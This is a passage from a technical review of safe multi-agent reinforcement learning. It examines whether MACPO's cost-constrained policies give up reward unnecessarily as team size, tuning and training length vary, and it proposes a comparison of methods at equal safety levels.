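These studies did not vary the width of a gap, though narrow passages are where one would most expect MACPO to be too cautious. The corridors in the original experiments were wide. One with folding walls was 12 metres across, which left about 8.4 metres after keeping 1.8 metres from each wall. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian were the only methods that learned to meet the limit there. Ahmad and colleagues included a traffic bottleneck, but MACPO's cars seem to have crashed there rather than waited at the entrance.

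### Larger teams

In theory, a larger team should make MACPO less safe. The worst-case bound on each agent's cost adds up the policy changes of all the agents, so it loosens as the team grows. The results of Du and colleagues fit this. They kept the area per agent constant by enlarging the square with the team, but MACPO's collisions per agent rose from 2.6 with three agents to 4.2 with nine. Its reward also collapsed, so the larger teams were not trading reward for safety.

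Results from the walking robots are harder to interpret, because adding agents divides the same body into smaller parts. Each agent then has fewer joints to control but more partners to coordinate with. In the speed-limit tests, MACPO earned the same reward with four agents on the Ant as with two. Zhao and colleagues found that its performance fell with six agents on ManyAgent Ant, which they attribute to the growing complexity of its calculations.

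Those calculations take time. On the Ant, MACPO processed 218 steps per second with two agents and 73 with eight, while MAFOCOPS dropped from 270 to 115. But both methods trained on the same number of steps, so slowness alone can't explain a lower reward, though larger approximation errors could.

### Slow learning that looks like caution

A policy can receive less reward than an equally safe one because it avoids actions that would be safe or because it has not yet learned the task. Comparing final scores does not distinguish these causes.

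Patel and Truong provide an odd example. They score each method by its best reward at any point in training when its cost was within the limit. By this measure, MACPO's 738 was lower than the 866 of MAPPO and the 1,023 of HAPPO, although neither of those has a safety limit and both ended with costs above 500. Their best compliant policies probably came early in training, before the robots had learned to run fast enough to break the limit. (MAPPO and HAPPO did not comply at any point on some tasks, so the averages may cover different tasks.)

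MACPO seems to have learned slowly in these tests. In the first million steps, its average reward was 622, compared with 881 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. More training can change such results completely, as it did for Shmueli and Shperberg's two-legged robot.

Settings unrelated to safety can affect performance just as much. Du and colleagues ran MACPO both with one policy network shared by all the agents, as in the table above, and with a separate network for each agent. With three separate networks, the team's reward fell from 1,482 to 577 and its success rate from 87% to 10%, while collisions hardly changed. Sharing lets every agent learn from the whole team's experience, so the version with separate networks was probably undertrained. Readers who saw only that version could easily have blamed the safety constraint for the 10% success rate.

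Tuning can favour either method in a comparison. Zhao and colleagues gave MAPPO-Lagrangian different penalty settings for different groups of tasks because its performance was sensitive to them, but used one set of values for MACPO on all the walking and running tasks. They chose MAFOCOPS's λ by trying several values. MACPO might have done better with similar tuning, although needing less tuning is a practical advantage.

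Recovery steps are a more direct link between safety and slow learning. SS-MARL learned slightly more slowly than InforMARL, a similar graph-based method that penalises collisions through the reward. Du and colleagues attribute the delay to recovery steps. SS-MARL still finished with more reward and fewer collisions, so the delay did no lasting harm in this case. (InforMARL's reward may include its collision penalties, which would make it look somewhat worse than it was.)

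Constraints can also hold back learning by discouraging exploration. The E2C method counters this by adding an entropy term, which rewards variety. It would be useful to test such a term in MACPO. If reward rose and violations did not, lost exploration would be part of the problem.

### When lower reward is the better choice

A cautious policy can be the right one if a collision does serious damage. In the earlier example with three policies, the shortcut earned 8.5 more reward than the detour but touched an obstacle in one episode out of ten, so it is worth taking only if a contact does less than 85 units of damage on the same scale. For a robot that might injure someone, the detour is clearly better.

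A stricter limit should also reduce reward somewhat. Du and colleagues trained SS-MARL with limits of 1 and 6 on a task with two agents and two obstacles. Under the stricter limit, the agents took noticeably longer but safer paths and learned more slowly. The shorter paths may not have met the stricter limit, so this result does not show excess caution.

Uncertainty is another reason to leave some slack. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's collision rate is below 1% takes about 300 test episodes without a collision. An operator who can't run that many tests may reasonably prefer a policy that stays further from obstacles.

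The same applies to robots that don't follow their planned paths exactly. A vehicle that drifts by 10 centimetres needs at least that much extra clearance, even if the simulation shows that a closer path is safe. When Du and colleagues tried SS-MARL on teams of three and six miniature vehicles, the vehicles stayed almost exactly on course and had no collisions, but they had a motion-capture system to track their positions.

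Safety during training also matters when policies are trained on physical robots. Co2PO's average cost on the speed-limit tasks peaked at 231, compared with 79 for MACPO and 2 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Co2PO is designed to allow early violations in exchange for faster learning, which makes sense in a simulator but could destroy a physical robot. By this standard, MAPPO-Lagrangian was the best choice in these tests, since it was the safest during training and its reward was only slightly lower than Co2PO's.

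### A comparison at equal safety

To find out whether MACPO gives up reward unnecessarily, researchers would have to train every method under a range of cost limits and compare policies that turn out equally safe. The HalfCheetah results show that using the same limit for every method is not enough.

Suppose MACPO earns a reward of 2,000 with violations in 2% of episodes under one limit, and 2,300 with violations in 5% under a looser one. A rival earns 2,200 with violations in 3%. A straight line between MACPO's two results gives a reward of about 2,100 at 3%, about 100 less than the rival at the same violation rate. Comparing the rival with only MACPO's first result would double the apparent loss, and comparing it with only the second would make MACPO look better than the rival.

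The limits should run from zero to a value so high that it never affects training. Each method needs the same amount of tuning and enough training for its reward to level off. For MACPO, researchers should repeat the sweep with several KL radii, since a performance loss that shrinks as the radius grows would suggest that the trust region is causing it. They should also measure safety for every method by both average cost and the share of episodes with a violation, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

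Reliably distinguishing a 2% violation rate from a 3% rate requires roughly 3,800 test episodes per method, far more than the 100 that Wang and colleagues used. In Formation, that would be about 190,000 simulation steps, or 13% of the length of one training run, which is manageable. Several training seeds are still necessary, because extra test episodes don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

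Task completion should have its own column, with the share of agents that reach their targets, the time they take and their final distance from the target. Counting only episodes in which the whole team succeeds can hide how often individual agents succeed. SS-MARL's success rate with nine agents is 3%, but if the agents succeeded independently, each would have reached its goal about 68% of the time. A team score of zero can also mean either that agents stopped just short of their targets or that they retreated to the corners.
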